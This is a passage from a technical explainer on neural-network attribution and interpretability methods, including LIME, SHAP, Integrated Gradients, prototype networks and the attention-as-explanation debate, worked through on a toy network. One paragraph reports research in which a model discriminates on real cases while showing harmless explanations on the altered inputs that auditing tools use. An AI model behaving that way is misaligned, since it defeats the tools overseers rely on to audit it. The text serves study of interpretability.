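| LRP, epsilon rule | (0.2, 0.4) | (0, 0) |
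| Integrated Gradients | (0.2, 0.4) | (1/3, 2/3) |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | (0.2, 0.4) | (1/3, 2/3) |

At (0.2, 0.2) the hidden unit is on, and it stays on back to the baseline. The network is linear in that region, so every method that measures contribution gives the same answer. They disagree only when the unit switches off between the baseline and the input.

### The axioms

When two methods disagree, an experiment may not show which one is wrong, because a strange heatmap can come from a bad method or from a network that relies on strange features. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore proposed axioms, properties that any good method should have.

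- **Sensitivity:** if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature must get a non-zero score.
- **Completeness:** the scores must add up to F(x) - F(b).
- **Implementation invariance:** two networks that give the same output for every input must receive the same scores.

Completeness implies sensitivity, since if only one feature changes, it must account for the whole difference in output. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) explains that completeness also gives each score a clear meaning as a share of that difference. The gradient violates sensitivity in the small network at (2,0). Only x1 differs from the baseline there, and the output has risen to 1, but the slope is zero.

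LRP and DeepLIFT violate implementation invariance. Sundararajan and colleagues give two networks that always produce the same output:

`ReLU(ReLU(x1) - 1 - ReLU(x2))`

`ReLU(ReLU(x1 - 1) - ReLU(x2))`

At the input (3,1) with baseline (0,0), DeepLIFT gives (1.5, -0.5) for one network and (2, -1) for the other, while Integrated Gradients gives (1.5, -0.5) for both. The difference counts against DeepLIFT if the user wants to know how the output depends on the input, because the two networks compute the same function. But an engineer studying the internal computation may want scores that reflect how each network reaches its output.

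Any route from the baseline to the input that never moves a feature backwards satisfies all three axioms, so they don't single out one method. In the small network, raising x1 first and then x2 gives (1, 0), while the opposite order gives (0, 1). Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single route that always treats interchangeable features equally. Averaging over all the orders also treats them equally and gives the Shapley value, which here is (1/2, 1/2).

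### Choosing a baseline

Choosing a baseline means choosing what to compare the output with. With a baseline of (0,0), the scores explain why the small network outputs 1 instead of 0. With a baseline of (1,0), the network outputs 1 for both the baseline and the input, so there is no difference to explain, and Integrated Gradients returns (0,0).

Even two baselines with the same output can lead to opposite conclusions. The small network also outputs 0 at (-1, 0.5). From this baseline to the input (1, 1), x1 moves by 2 and x2 by only 0.5, and Integrated Gradients gives (2/3, 1/3). Now x1 appears twice as important as x2, although neither the network nor the input has changed.

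Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no signal and gives an output near zero. A black image usually meets both conditions, but black pixels then always score zero because they equal their baseline value, even if they belong to a black cat that the network has recognised. For language, they use a list of zeros in place of each word's numerical code. This matches no real word, but they found that it worked well.

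For DNA, Shrikumar and colleagues used either the average frequency of each letter or many shuffled copies of the sequence as the reference input. They suggest that users ask, "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" A refused mortgage applicant might reasonably choose someone the bank only just approved, while a bank checking its model might prefer the average applicant. Their heatmaps or score lists could differ and both be correct.

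### What the impossibility theorem rules out

People often use contribution scores to predict what would happen if a feature changed. For example, a team studying eligibility rules for cancer trials took Shapley values close to zero to mean that a rule had no effect on patient survival. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) proves that such inferences can be no better than guessing.

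The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, such as Integrated Gradients and SHAP. Linear here means that if a model adds up separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function. The theorem assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its current value and that the baseline includes values outside the range of changes that interests the user. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to include functions made of a few straight pieces, which is true of ReLU networks of reasonable size.

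For example, suppose models A and B each take one input, x. A outputs x. B outputs 3x up to x = 0.5 and 2 - x after that. Both output 0 at the baseline 0 and 1 at x = 1, so a complete method must give x a score of 1 in both models. But raising x slightly above 1 increases A's output and decreases B's, so someone who sees only the score can't tell the models apart. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any local behaviour and any score, some model in the class has both.

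Suppose a user must decide from the scores whether increasing a feature raises or lowers the output. The user has one worst-case probability of being right when the output rises and another when it falls. By the theorem, these two probabilities add up to at most 1, a total that a coin toss already reaches with 0.5 for each.

The worst case might never occur in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. They tested whether the scores could show if raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. Integrated Gradients and SHAP performed close to random guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to chance on images. The image result is less damaging than it sounds, because the experiment treated single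 pixels as features, while people usually look at whole regions of a heatmap.

The scores are correct despite the theorem. At (1,1) in the small network, x2 accounts for 2/3 of the rise from the baseline, although changing x2 slightly has no effect. The mistake occurs when users read a contribution as a sensitivity. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes the theorem as proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. That is a different claim, since Integrated Gradients satisfies both of the theorem's conditions.

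If the model is linear, all the common methods recover its behaviour. Gradients are reliable for small enough changes to the input. For larger changes, a user can change the input many times and observe the output. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to check whether a model responds to a watermark of ten pixels, with no false alarms and a detection rate above 90%. This assumes that the output never changes faster than the input, and the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features. They advise deciding exactly what one wants to know and testing that directly.

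### Attribution and causes in the world

A perfect account of the model may still reveal little about the world. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) describes a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure also rises with age, so a good model uses age to correct the blood pressure reading. Age then receives a score, although a patient's age alone reveals nothing about the disease. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable.

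Haufe and colleagues report that gradients, LRP, Integrated Gradients, LIME and SHAP all assign importance to suppressors. They conclude that these methods can't reliably support scientific discovery or show where to intervene. When age is a suppressor, its score still describes the model correctly, because changing the age input would change the output. But a doctor couldn't conclude from that score that age is a risk factor for patients.

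The same gap affects advice on how to get a better result. A higher salary on a loan application may raise the model's score without making the applicant more likely to repay. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a genetic condition that affects behaviour: treating the behaviour may change the model's output, but the patient still has the condition. To learn about causes, researchers need to know how the data came about, which the scores don't show. Haufe and colleagues add that the axioms are useful sanity checks but don't define what a correct explanation is.

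### Large models and unstable scores

All these methods become harder to use as models grow. A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token of an answer has its own attribution. Sundararajan and colleagues did this for a translation system and found that the German "Morgen" depended mostly on the English "morning", as expected. A prompt of 10,000 tokens and an answer of 500 would produce five million scores. Integrated Gradients with 300 points would need 150,000 gradient computations. Occluding the prompt one token at a time would need 10,000 extra runs. Occlusion also works poorly when information is redundant, and long prompts often repeat their important facts.

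Grad-CAM also needs adapting before it works on many current image models, which are transformers with no convolutional layers.

The results also vary with the method and the trained network. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the typical rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means identical rankings. *Signal or noise?*, a study of networks that classify heart recordings, kept the data and the task the same but retrained the networks from different random starting points. The networks were all accurate, yet their heatmaps had an average correlation of 0.52. Equally accurate networks may compute different functions, so this doesn't prove that the methods violate implementation invariance. Even so, one network's heatmap may be unreliable evidence about the heart.

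Correlated features make some of this instability unavoidable. If two features carry nearly the same information, one accurate model may rely on the first and another on the second. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of such features can be faithful, stable and complete at once, and the proof is verified in the proof language Lean.

Sarpong and Commey argue that every method of this kind depends on assumptions, which they want researchers to publish with the heatmap. These assumptions include what counts as a missing feature, which baseline and path the method uses, how it alters the input, and how it passes credit through the layers. For the small network at (1,1), changing these choices alone can change the attributions from (0, 0) to (1/3, 2/3) or (2/3, 1/3).

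## Imitating the network with a simpler model

Distillation trains a surrogate h to imitate the network f, so that `h(x) ≈ f(x)`. This requires no hand-labeled data, because the network's outputs serve as the labels.

Engineers also use "distillation" to mean a way of making models smaller. In 2015 Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues described how to train one network to reproduce the combined outputs of several. The new network needs less computation but is no easier to understand. A surrogate used for explanation has to be something a person can follow, such as a short formula or a small decision tree. Ras and colleagues call it a myth that a surrogate always performs worse than the network, since it can learn from what the network has already found in the data. But they treat its explanation as a "hypothesis" about why the network chose a label.

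### LIME

A surrogate can stay small if it only has to be right near one input. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, built LIME on this idea. It has four steps:

1. Describe the input with features a person can understand, each of which is either on or off. In a text these are words, and in a photograph they are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. The network itself may use quite different features.
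2. Make many altered copies by switching off random sets of features (deleting words or greying out patches), and run the network on each copy.
3. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original: `weight = exp(-distance^2 / width^2)`.
4. Fit a linear formula to the outputs, using at most K features so that people can read it. The coefficients are the explanation.

The formula h minimises this total, where z is an altered copy:

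`sum over z of weight(z) * (f(z) - h(z))^2 + complexity(h)`

The complexity term enforces the limit of K features. In 2016, explaining a prediction on a laptop took under three seconds for a model made of 1,000 decision trees, but about ten minutes for an image network.

In the small network `f = 1 - ReLU(1 - x1 - 2*x2)`, suppose that switching off an input sets it to 0. At (1,1) there are four possible copies, including the original, and their outputs are 0, 1, 1 and 1. If all four count equally, the best linear formula is:

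`h = 1/4 + 1/2*x1 + 1/2*x2`

The two inputs get equal scores, which seems reasonable. But at (1,1), the input it is meant to explain, the formula predicts 1.25, although the network's output never exceeds 1.

Proximity weights improve the prediction and change the scores. If switching off an input divides a copy's weight by four, the prediction at (1,1) falls to 1.04 and both coefficients fall to 0.2. As the neighbourhood narrows further, the coefficients approach 0, the score that occlusion gives. LIME can therefore return any score between 0 and 1/2 here, depending on the neighbourhood's width, which the user may never have checked. If K = 1, LIME would also have to drop one input, with no basis in the four outputs for choosing which.

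Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether such explanations help people notice a bad model. To make one, they trained a classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. Of 27 people who saw ten of its predictions, 10 trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible clue. After LIME highlighted the parts of the pictures that mattered, 3 trusted the classifier and 25 mentioned snow. This is good evidence that LIME can expose a fault that occupies a visible patch. Ribeiro and colleagues also say that LIME would miss the fault in a model that labels sepia photographs "retro", because no single patch is responsible for the label.

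LIME doesn't show how far from the original input its coefficients remain valid. Anchors, a later method by the same researchers, addresses this with semi-local rules, each with a stated reliability.

### Shapley values and SHAP

LIME's weights are a matter of judgment. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, looked for a principled choice and found it in the Shapley value. Let v(S) be the output when only the features in the set S are present, and let n be the number of features. The score of feature i is:

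`a_i = sum over S of |S|! * (n - |S| - 1)! / n! * [v(S and i) - v(S)]`

The sum covers every set S of features that excludes i. The bracket is the change in output when i is added to S, and the fraction is the probability that exactly the features in S come before i in a random order. The score is therefore the average change in output when feature i is added, taken over all orders.

In the small network with a baseline of (0,0), whichever input is added first raises the output from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Averaged over both orders, each input contributes 1/2.

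Lundberg and Lee prove that these are the only additive scores with three properties:

- Local accuracy, or completeness: the scores and the starting value add up to the output.
- Missingness: an absent feature scores zero.
- Consistency: if a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before to every set of other features, its score must not fall.

The equally weighted LIME fit breaks local accuracy because its parts add up to 1.25. Integrated Gradients breaks consistency because it gives (1/3, 2/3) for f but (1/2, 1/2) for the second small network, g, which has the same outputs for all four on/off inputs. The results differ because the two networks have different slopes between those inputs. These slopes matter for continuous measurements but not for yes-or-no answers.

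Exact Shapley values need an output for every set of features, and 20 features already have more than a million sets. KernelSHAP reduces the work by running a regression like LIME's on a sample of sets, with no complexity penalty and with these weights:

`weight(S) = (n - 1) / (number of sets of size |S| * |S| * (n - |S|))`

With ten features, KernelSHAP gives a copy with only one feature on 70 times the weight of a copy with five on. LIME would give the first copy the smaller weight, because it is further from the original. KernelSHAP's weight is infinite for copies with no features or all features on, so the surrogate has to match the network exactly on both. For the small network, the surrogate is `h = 1/2*x1 + 1/2*x2`, which is right at (0,0) and (1,1) but too low by 1/2 at (1,0) and (0,1). The equally weighted fit has the same coefficients for x1 and x2, but is off by 1/4 at all four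 points.

### Filling in absent features

Most networks can't run with an input missing, so something has to take its place. Sarpong and Commey distinguish three options. The simplest is a fixed baseline, such as 0. The marginal option draws replacement values from the data regardless of the features that are present, and averages the outputs. The conditional option draws only values that occur together with the features that are present.

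Using marginal or conditional Shapley values can change which features get any credit. Suppose a model outputs x1 and ignores x2, but in the data x2 is always a copy of x1, and both are 0 half the time and 1 otherwise. At (1,1), the output is 1/2 above average. The marginal Shapley values are (1/2, 0), because only x1 affects the output. The conditional ones are (1/4, 1/4), because knowing either feature is enough to predict the output.

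Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with the conditional option. To make the calculation practical, they suggest assuming that the features are independent, which turns the conditional option into the marginal one. An auditor checking whether a model reads a forbidden feature would want marginal values, since conditional ones can give credit to a feature that the model ignores. But the marginal option runs the model on combinations such as (0,1), which never occur in the data and which the model wasn't trained on.

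### Translating the whole network

A common surrogate in model translation is a decision tree trained on the network's outputs for a whole dataset. For the small network with on/off inputs, the tree first tests whether x1 is 1. If so, it outputs 1. If not, it tests whether x2 is 1, and outputs 1 if it is and 0 if it isn't. Each path through the tree is an if-then rule, and together the rules are equivalent to "x1 or x2".

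This translation is exact on the four on/off inputs, but it can mislead. A reader might think x1 matters more because the tree tests it first, but a tree that starts with x2 is equally accurate. The rule also fails between the on/off inputs. At (0.2, 0.2) the network outputs 0.6, which is neither true nor false. If inputs of 0.5 or more count as true, the rule gives 0 at (0.4, 0.4), where the network outputs 1.

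A larger tree can match the network more closely, but it soon becomes unreadable. Ordinary trees compare one input at a time with a threshold, so they divide the space of inputs into rectangles and give each rectangle one output. The small network's output rises diagonally, which rectangles can only approximate with steps. To stay within 0.1 of the network for all inputs between 0 and 1, a tree needs at least 32 rectangles, although five numbers define the network.

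A finite-state automaton can also imitate a recurrent network, which reads a sequence one symbol at a time and keeps a running summary in its hidden units. To build the automaton, researchers group similar summaries, treat each group as a state, and record which state follows when a given symbol arrives. If a network has learned to tell whether a string contains an odd number of 1s, the automaton might need only two states, "even so far" and "odd so far", with each 1 switching between them. This explanation covers strings of any length, but grouping discards small differences between summaries, and these may add up over a long string. Some tasks also have no exact finite-state automaton. For instance, checking whether brackets match at any depth would take infinitely many states.

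An automaton made this way at least uses the network's hidden values. Ras and colleagues warn that a surrogate tree trained only on the network's outputs offers no deep insight into how the network represents its data.

### Eight methods as one calculation

Most of the methods that score input features can also count as surrogates. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that eight of them fit a linear model h to the network around the input. They differ in the neighbourhood, meaning which altered inputs count, and in the loss, meaning what h has to match. Some match the network's outputs. Others match its gradients, with this loss:

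`loss = |gradient of f - gradient of h|^2`

Two of the eight methods have not come up before. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over copies of the input with random noise added, and C-LIME is a version of LIME that adds noise instead of switching features off. The last column gives each method's scores for the small network at (1,1), with a baseline of (0,0). For SmoothGrad and C-LIME, the noise has a standard deviation of 1.

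| Method | Neighbourhood | h matches | Scores at (1,1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Noise that shrinks to nothing | Gradients | (0, 0) |
| SmoothGrad | Noise around the input | Gradients | (0.19, 0.37) |
| C-LIME | Noise around the input | Outputs | (0.19, 0.37) |
| Integrated Gradients | Copies scaled from zero to full size | Gradients | (1/3, 2/3) |
| Gradient times input | Copies scaled to just below full size | Gradients | (0, 0) |
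| LIME | Features on or off, nearby copies count more | Outputs | From (0, 0) to (1/2, 1/2) |
| KernelSHAP | Features on or off, Shapley weights | Outputs | (1/2, 1/2) |
| Occlusion | One feature at a time | Outputs | (0, 0) |

For the methods that match gradients, the result is partly a restatement. A linear model has the same gradient everywhere, so the best match is the average gradient over the neighbourhood. It is still useful because it makes the neighbourhood explicit. The framework doesn't cover DeepLIFT, Grad-CAM, deconvolution or guided backpropagation.

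Han and colleagues also prove a "no free lunch" theorem. However well an explanation fits one neighbourhood, its error in some other neighbourhood is at least as large as the worst error of the best possible simple model. For the small network, every linear formula is wrong by at least 1/4 on at least one of the four on/off inputs. The gradient's surrogate, which is always 1, matches the network exactly near (1,1) but is wrong by 1 at (0,0).

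Han and colleagues propose choosing among the methods by testing whether they return the network's weights when the network is itself linear. For continuous inputs, the gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME pass this test, while Integrated Gradients, KernelSHAP and the others return each weight multiplied by its input. Han and colleagues therefore recommend the first group for continuous data, and LIME, KernelSHAP or occlusion for on/off data. But the test favours sensitivity over contribution, and an investor who wants to know where $115,000 came from needs the weights multiplied by the inputs.

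### Why explanations disagree

Different neighbourhoods help to explain why methods often disagree about the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Twenty-two almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Nearly all thought the raw scores of different methods were not comparable. They looked instead at which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the prediction.

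Krishna and colleagues turned these criteria into six measures and used them to compare six methods: LIME, KernelSHAP, the gradient, gradient times input, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients. The data included records of criminal defendants, loan applications, news articles and photographs. For a network that classified news articles, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the top 11 words. For photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored whole regions, had a rank correlation of 0.90, while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

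Some of the six measures are less informative than others. One is the fraction of the top five features that two methods share, but the defendants' records have only seven features. Any two sets of five must share at least three, so the score can't fall below 0.6.

The pattern of disagreement fits the account of Han and colleagues. On the defendants' records and loan applications, the gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed with Integrated Gradients, while methods from different pairs disagreed strongly. The first pair uses noise around the input and the second uses scaled copies of it. Methods can disagree and all be correct. In the small network, (0, 0), (1/3, 2/3) and (1/2, 1/2) are correct answers to different questions. Methods can also be wrong in different ways, and Krishna and colleagues suggest that complex models may lead them to produce "differently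 false explanations". Agreement doesn't prove correctness either, since the gradient and occlusion both give (0, 0) at (1, 1) for unrelated reasons.

In a second study, 25 people from universities and companies compared pairs of explanations and said which they would rely on. When the explanations disagreed, they chose KernelSHAP 67% of the times it was offered and gradient times input only 7%. Their reasons included a method's theory or recent publication, a match with their intuition, and the habit of using LIME or SHAP for tabular data. Krishna and colleagues report that 86% of responses about daily work, from 12 of the 14 people who had met the problem there, described arbitrary rules of thumb or no way of resolving disagreements. This shows that the difficulty is real but not how common it is.

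Four years later, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found similar habits among 34 researchers and practitioners. Of these, 24 had used feature attribution, and between them they had used 16 techniques. About half of all respondents had chosen their method because it was easy to implement or well documented, and fewer than a third because rigorous research supported it.

The same method can also give different explanations when its settings change, as *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) notes for occlusion. LIME's explanations also vary because of randomness in the method itself. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) found that LIME's scores for the same case varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much as SHAP's.

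*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) tries to reduce disagreement between explanation methods by making their agreement part of a network's training. This gives users more consistent scores, but it changes the model to suit the explanations, so it can't help with a network already in use.

*GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) divides the model's inputs into regions without changing the model. It traces disagreement between explanation methods to features that interact and features that depend on each other. In the small network, the cause is interaction. Measuring what each input adds on its own gives (1, 1), measuring what its removal takes away gives (0, 0), and the Shapley value gives (1/2, 1/2). All three methods agree on x1 once x2 is fixed. If x2 is fixed at 1, x1 makes no difference and gets a score of 0. If x2 is fixed at 0, the output equals x1. However,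 the user now has two explanations to read instead of one, and a network with many interactions could need many regions.

### Whether a surrogate explains the network

Critics object that a surrogate's coefficients or rules explain only the surrogate. If the surrogate h and the network f reach the same output in different ways, an explanation of h may be entirely wrong about f.

Ribeiro and colleagues reply that users can measure how well the surrogate matches the model on the altered copies and see that figure beside the explanation. For the small network, the equally weighted LIME fit accounts for two thirds of the variation in the four outputs, so the user can tell that a linear formula misses something. Ribeiro and colleagues also tested LIME on models that used at most ten known features for any prediction, and it found more than 90% of those features on average. But these models were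 small decision trees and sparse linear formulas, which should be easier to imitate than a deep network.

Even a tree that copies a network's predictions perfectly on the available data may rely on different features. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared models that made the same predictions on 24 datasets. Models of the same type mostly agreed on which features mattered, but models of different types, such as trees and linear models, often didn't.

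The altered copies, such as a photograph covered in grey patches, may also be unlike any real input. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed that a model that discriminates on real cases can still receive harmless-looking explanations if it behaves differently on the altered copies. Measuring the surrogate's accuracy on those copies wouldn't reveal the problem, because the surrogate may match the model well there.

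The reply to the critics therefore works only if the user knows something more about the model. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) reaches the same conclusion by analyzing what a user learns from an explanation beyond the prediction. Common local explanations add no information if the model could be any function, but they do if the user knows that the model is simple or changes slowly. For example, the gradient of (0, 0) at (1, 1) doesn't by itself guarantee anything about the output some distance away. If the user also knows that the slopes stay the same within 0.5 of that point, the output must stay at 1 throughout that range.

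## Networks built to explain themselves

Intrinsic methods need no surrogate. Ras and colleagues count a network as intrinsic if its output includes an explanation or if people can easily derive one from its design. Designers can build such networks in three ways, which differ in how far users can rely on the resulting explanations.

Suppose an engineer wants a model that explains itself and gives the same outputs as the small network `f = 1 - ReLU(1 - x1 - 2*x2)` for inputs of 0 and 1. One option is the rule "if x1 is 1, output 1; otherwise output x2". The rule is both the explanation and the computation, so the explanation can't be wrong about the model. Another option is to output `a1*x1 + a2*x2`, where a1 and a2 are attention weights that add up to 1 and that another part of the network computes from the inputs. These weights are a by-product of the computation. The network uses them,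 but a large weight doesn't always mean that the input mattered. The engineer could also add a second output to f, such as the sentence "because x1 is on". This sentence need not describe how f computes its main output, because the part that writes it could change completely while the main output stayed at 1.

The field guide's joint-training branch contains both networks that write justifications and networks whose explanation is the computation.

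### Prototype networks

A birdwatcher may identify a clay-coloured sparrow by pointing out that its head looks like a typical head of that species. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, designed ProtoPNet to classify images in a similar way, and trained it on photographs of 200 bird species. It processes a new photograph in four steps:

1. Convolutional layers turn the photograph into a 7-by-7 grid. Each cell holds a list of numbers that describes one region.
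2. The network measures the distance d between every cell and each of 2,000 prototypes, ten per species. A prototype is the list of numbers for one region of a training photograph.
3. It converts each distance into a similarity score, `log((d^2 + 1) / (d^2 + epsilon))`, which is high for a close match and near zero for a poor one. Epsilon is a small constant that keeps the score finite when d is 0.
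4. For each prototype, it keeps only the score of the best-matching cell. A weighted sum of these scores gives each species its total.

In one photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the head matched a prototype head with a score of 6.499 and the wing a prototype wing with a score of 4.392. The user sees the head and wing next to the training photographs they resemble.

Training first adjusts the convolutional layers and the prototypes together. The loss penalises wrong labels, and it is lower when each photograph has a region close to a prototype of its own species and no region close to a prototype of another. Training then replaces each prototype with the nearest region from a real photograph of the same species, so that the prototype can be shown as a picture. Finally, it adjusts the weights in the sum, pushing towards zero those that make resemblance to one species count as evidence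 against another.

Chen and colleagues built ProtoPNet on six existing networks and compared each version with the original. Accuracy fell by up to 3.5 percentage points for four of them and rose for the other two. Adding the scores of three ProtoPNets gave 84.8% accuracy on cropped photographs, close to the best rivals, but gave users three times as many prototypes to look at. On uncropped photographs, a combination of three reached 80.8%, compared with 86.5% for the best rival.

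The weighted sum is easy to check, but the similarity scores come from convolutional layers that are as opaque as those of any other network. "This looks like that" is only a good explanation if regions with high similarity scores also look alike to a person. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) showed in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* that this may not hold. They added noise, too faint for people to notice, to small parts of a bird photograph. ProtoPNet still named the species correctly, but it matched a prototype of a head to the bird's stomach, with a higher score than the real head had received.

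Someone has to design such noise, so it may never occur in ordinary photographs. In a second, more worrying experiment, Hoffmann and colleagues applied strong JPEG compression to the training images of 100 of the 200 species, as might happen if the images came from different sources. When they tested the network on uncompressed photographs of those species, the similarity scores dropped sharply, although the pictures looked almost the same to a person. The network had partly learned to recognise compression, and nothing in its explanations revealed this. People can easily spot a mistake about a bird's head, but Hoffmann and colleagues warn that similar mistakes in medical images would be harder to notice.

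Studies with people also found a mismatch. *HIVE* (2021) tested ProtoTree, which arranges prototypes in a decision tree, and found a correlation of only 0.06 between the model's similarity scores and people's ratings. In *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models* (2022), 15 people matched prototypes from ProtoPNet to one of ten classes. They were right 98% of the time but judged only 27% of the prototypes fully useful for identifying the class.

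A prototype also doesn't show whether the match depends on colour, shape or texture. In *This looks like what?*, Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025) reviewed 53 papers on prototype networks, 42 of them about images, and concluded that the networks have not become a competitive alternative to post-hoc methods. Nobody knows how to choose the number of prototypes. Adding more usually makes the network more accurate, but a larger set is harder to read.

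### Concept bottlenecks and self-explaining networks

A concept bottleneck model explains its answers with named concepts instead of pictures. Its first stage predicts from the image whether each concept on a fixed list is present, and its second stage predicts the answer from those concepts alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) tested the design on grading osteoarthritis, where "bone spurs present" might be a concept, and on identifying birds, where wing colour might be one.

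This design lets people intervene. If the model predicts a bone spur that a doctor knows isn't there, the doctor can correct the concept and see how the grade changes. The concept's internal score may not range from 0 to 1, so a common convention, described in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), sets "absent" to the 5th percentile of scores in the data and "present" to the 95th.

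Concept scores can carry more information than their names suggest. Suppose the score for "red wing" is usually 0.8 for one species and 0.9 for another. Both scores mean that the wing is red, but the second stage can use the difference to tell the species apart. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) notes that this leakage can occur when developers train the two stages together. They can instead train the stages separately, as *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) does. The second stage then learns from the true concepts, which are either present or absent, so it cannot learn from small differences in score.

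Separate training doesn't guarantee that the first stage detects concepts from the right features. For example, it could detect "red wing" from the kind of tree that red-winged birds sit in. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) applied post-hoc methods to these models and found that the concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the image. That evidence depends on the reliability of the post-hoc methods, but it casts doubt on a design that was supposed to make them unnecessary.

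Concept labels are another obstacle because someone has to mark every concept in every training image. Label-free versions get a list of concepts from a language model and replace the human labels with scores from CLIP, a model that rates how well a text fits an image. CLIP can be wrong about what an image contains, and its mistakes carry over to the concepts.

Self-explaining neural networks (SENNs), which David Alvarez-Melis and Tommi Jaakkola proposed in 2018, learn their own concepts. The output is a weighted sum:

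`f(x) = sum over i of theta_i(x) * h_i(x)`

Here h_i(x) is the strength of concept i in the input, and theta_i(x) is the weight of that concept for this input. The formula looks like linear regression, except that the weights change from one input to the next. Suppose the concepts are x1 and x2. At (1,1), the weights (1/3, 2/3), (1/2, 1/2) and (1, 0) all give the small network's output of 1, so the correct output doesn't determine the explanation. Training therefore includes a penalty that keeps the weights similar for similar inputs. The user sees the weights used to compute the output, but not why the network produced them.

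### Explanations as a second output

Joint training can also teach a network to write an explanation alongside its answer. For each training example, the network minimises a combined loss:

`total loss = alpha * answer loss + explanation loss`

The explanation loss measures how far the network's explanation is from a reference, usually one that a person wrote. Alpha sets how much the answer counts relative to the explanation.

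In 2016 Hendricks and colleagues trained a network to name what a photograph shows and justify the label in a sentence. Training rewarded sentences that set the class apart from others, which an ordinary caption might not do. Readers need no technical knowledge to follow such a sentence. But a network could use the sea in the background to recognise a gull and still achieve a low explanation loss by writing about the beak, because the person who wrote the reference explanation mentioned the beak. The loss rewards plausible explanations and only incidentally rewards faithful ones. Ras and colleagues add that the explanations are sometimes inconsistent and that suitable training data is hard to obtain.

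Some jointly trained networks make the answer depend on the explanation. For sentiment analysis, Lei and colleagues (2016) trained one part of a network to select a few words from a text and another part to predict the sentiment from those words alone. The rest of the text can affect the prediction only by influencing which words are selected. However, the part that selects the words reads the whole text, and the network doesn't explain how it chooses them.

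### The dispute over attention

In 2019 two papers disagreed about whether attention weights explain a network's output. Both studied recurrent networks that classify text. An encoder turns each word t into a list of numbers h_t. Because the encoder reads the text forwards and backwards, h_t also contains information about other words. Attention then gives each word a weight a_t, and the output depends on the weighted average:

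`summary = sum over words t of a_t * h_t`

Readers of an attention heatmap often treat the highlighted words as responsible for the output. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued that if this were right, attention weights should agree with other measures of importance, and changing the weights should change the output. They tested both predictions on text classification, question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

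Jain and Wallace first compared the ranking of words by attention with the ranking by gradient. The average rank correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.47, depending on the dataset and label. Rankings based on leaving out one word at a time agreed with attention about as poorly. When they used a simpler encoder that processes each word separately, the correlation with the gradient rose to between 0.48 and 0.84. The weak agreement therefore probably arises because the original encoder mixes information between words, so that a weight on one word also gives weight to its neighbours.

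Next, Jain and Wallace changed the attention weights and kept the rest of the network fixed. One network gave a film review a 0.01 probability of being positive, with a high weight on "waste". Moving the attention to other words, such as "was", left the probability at 0.01, and randomly shuffling the weights typically changed it by only 0.006. For many texts in every dataset, they found very different weights that barely changed the output. Medical notes that indicated diabetes were an exception, because a few words were decisive and moving attention away from them changed the prediction.

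The attention version of the small network behaves the same way. On the input (1,0), it outputs 1 only if all the weight is on x1, so the weights are informative. On (1,1), it outputs 1 with any weights, so weights of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) fit the output equally well.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the changed weights. Jain and Wallace had adjusted them separately for each text, and no trained network had produced them. An average film review in the data has 179 words, which leaves 179 weights to adjust and only one output to match, so unsurprisingly many combinations produce that output. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that finding another explanation doesn't make the original one false.

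They proposed four tests of their own. The simplest was to give every word the same weight. On two news datasets this hardly reduced performance, so attention could not have explained much there. They also retrained the same network from eight random starting points to see how much the attention weights vary by chance. For some diabetes notes the weights varied widely, which makes Jain and Wallace's alternative weights less striking.

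In a third test, they trained a whole network to match the original predictions while using attention weights as different from the original ones as possible. This worked on all four remaining datasets with almost no loss of performance, although the weights were less extreme than those of Jain and Wallace. The last test used attention weights from different sources to guide a simple model that reads each word in isolation. The table gives the simple model's F1 scores, which account for both missed cases and false alarms. A perfect score is 1.

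| Source of the weights | Diabetes notes | Anaemia notes | Short film comments | Full film reviews |
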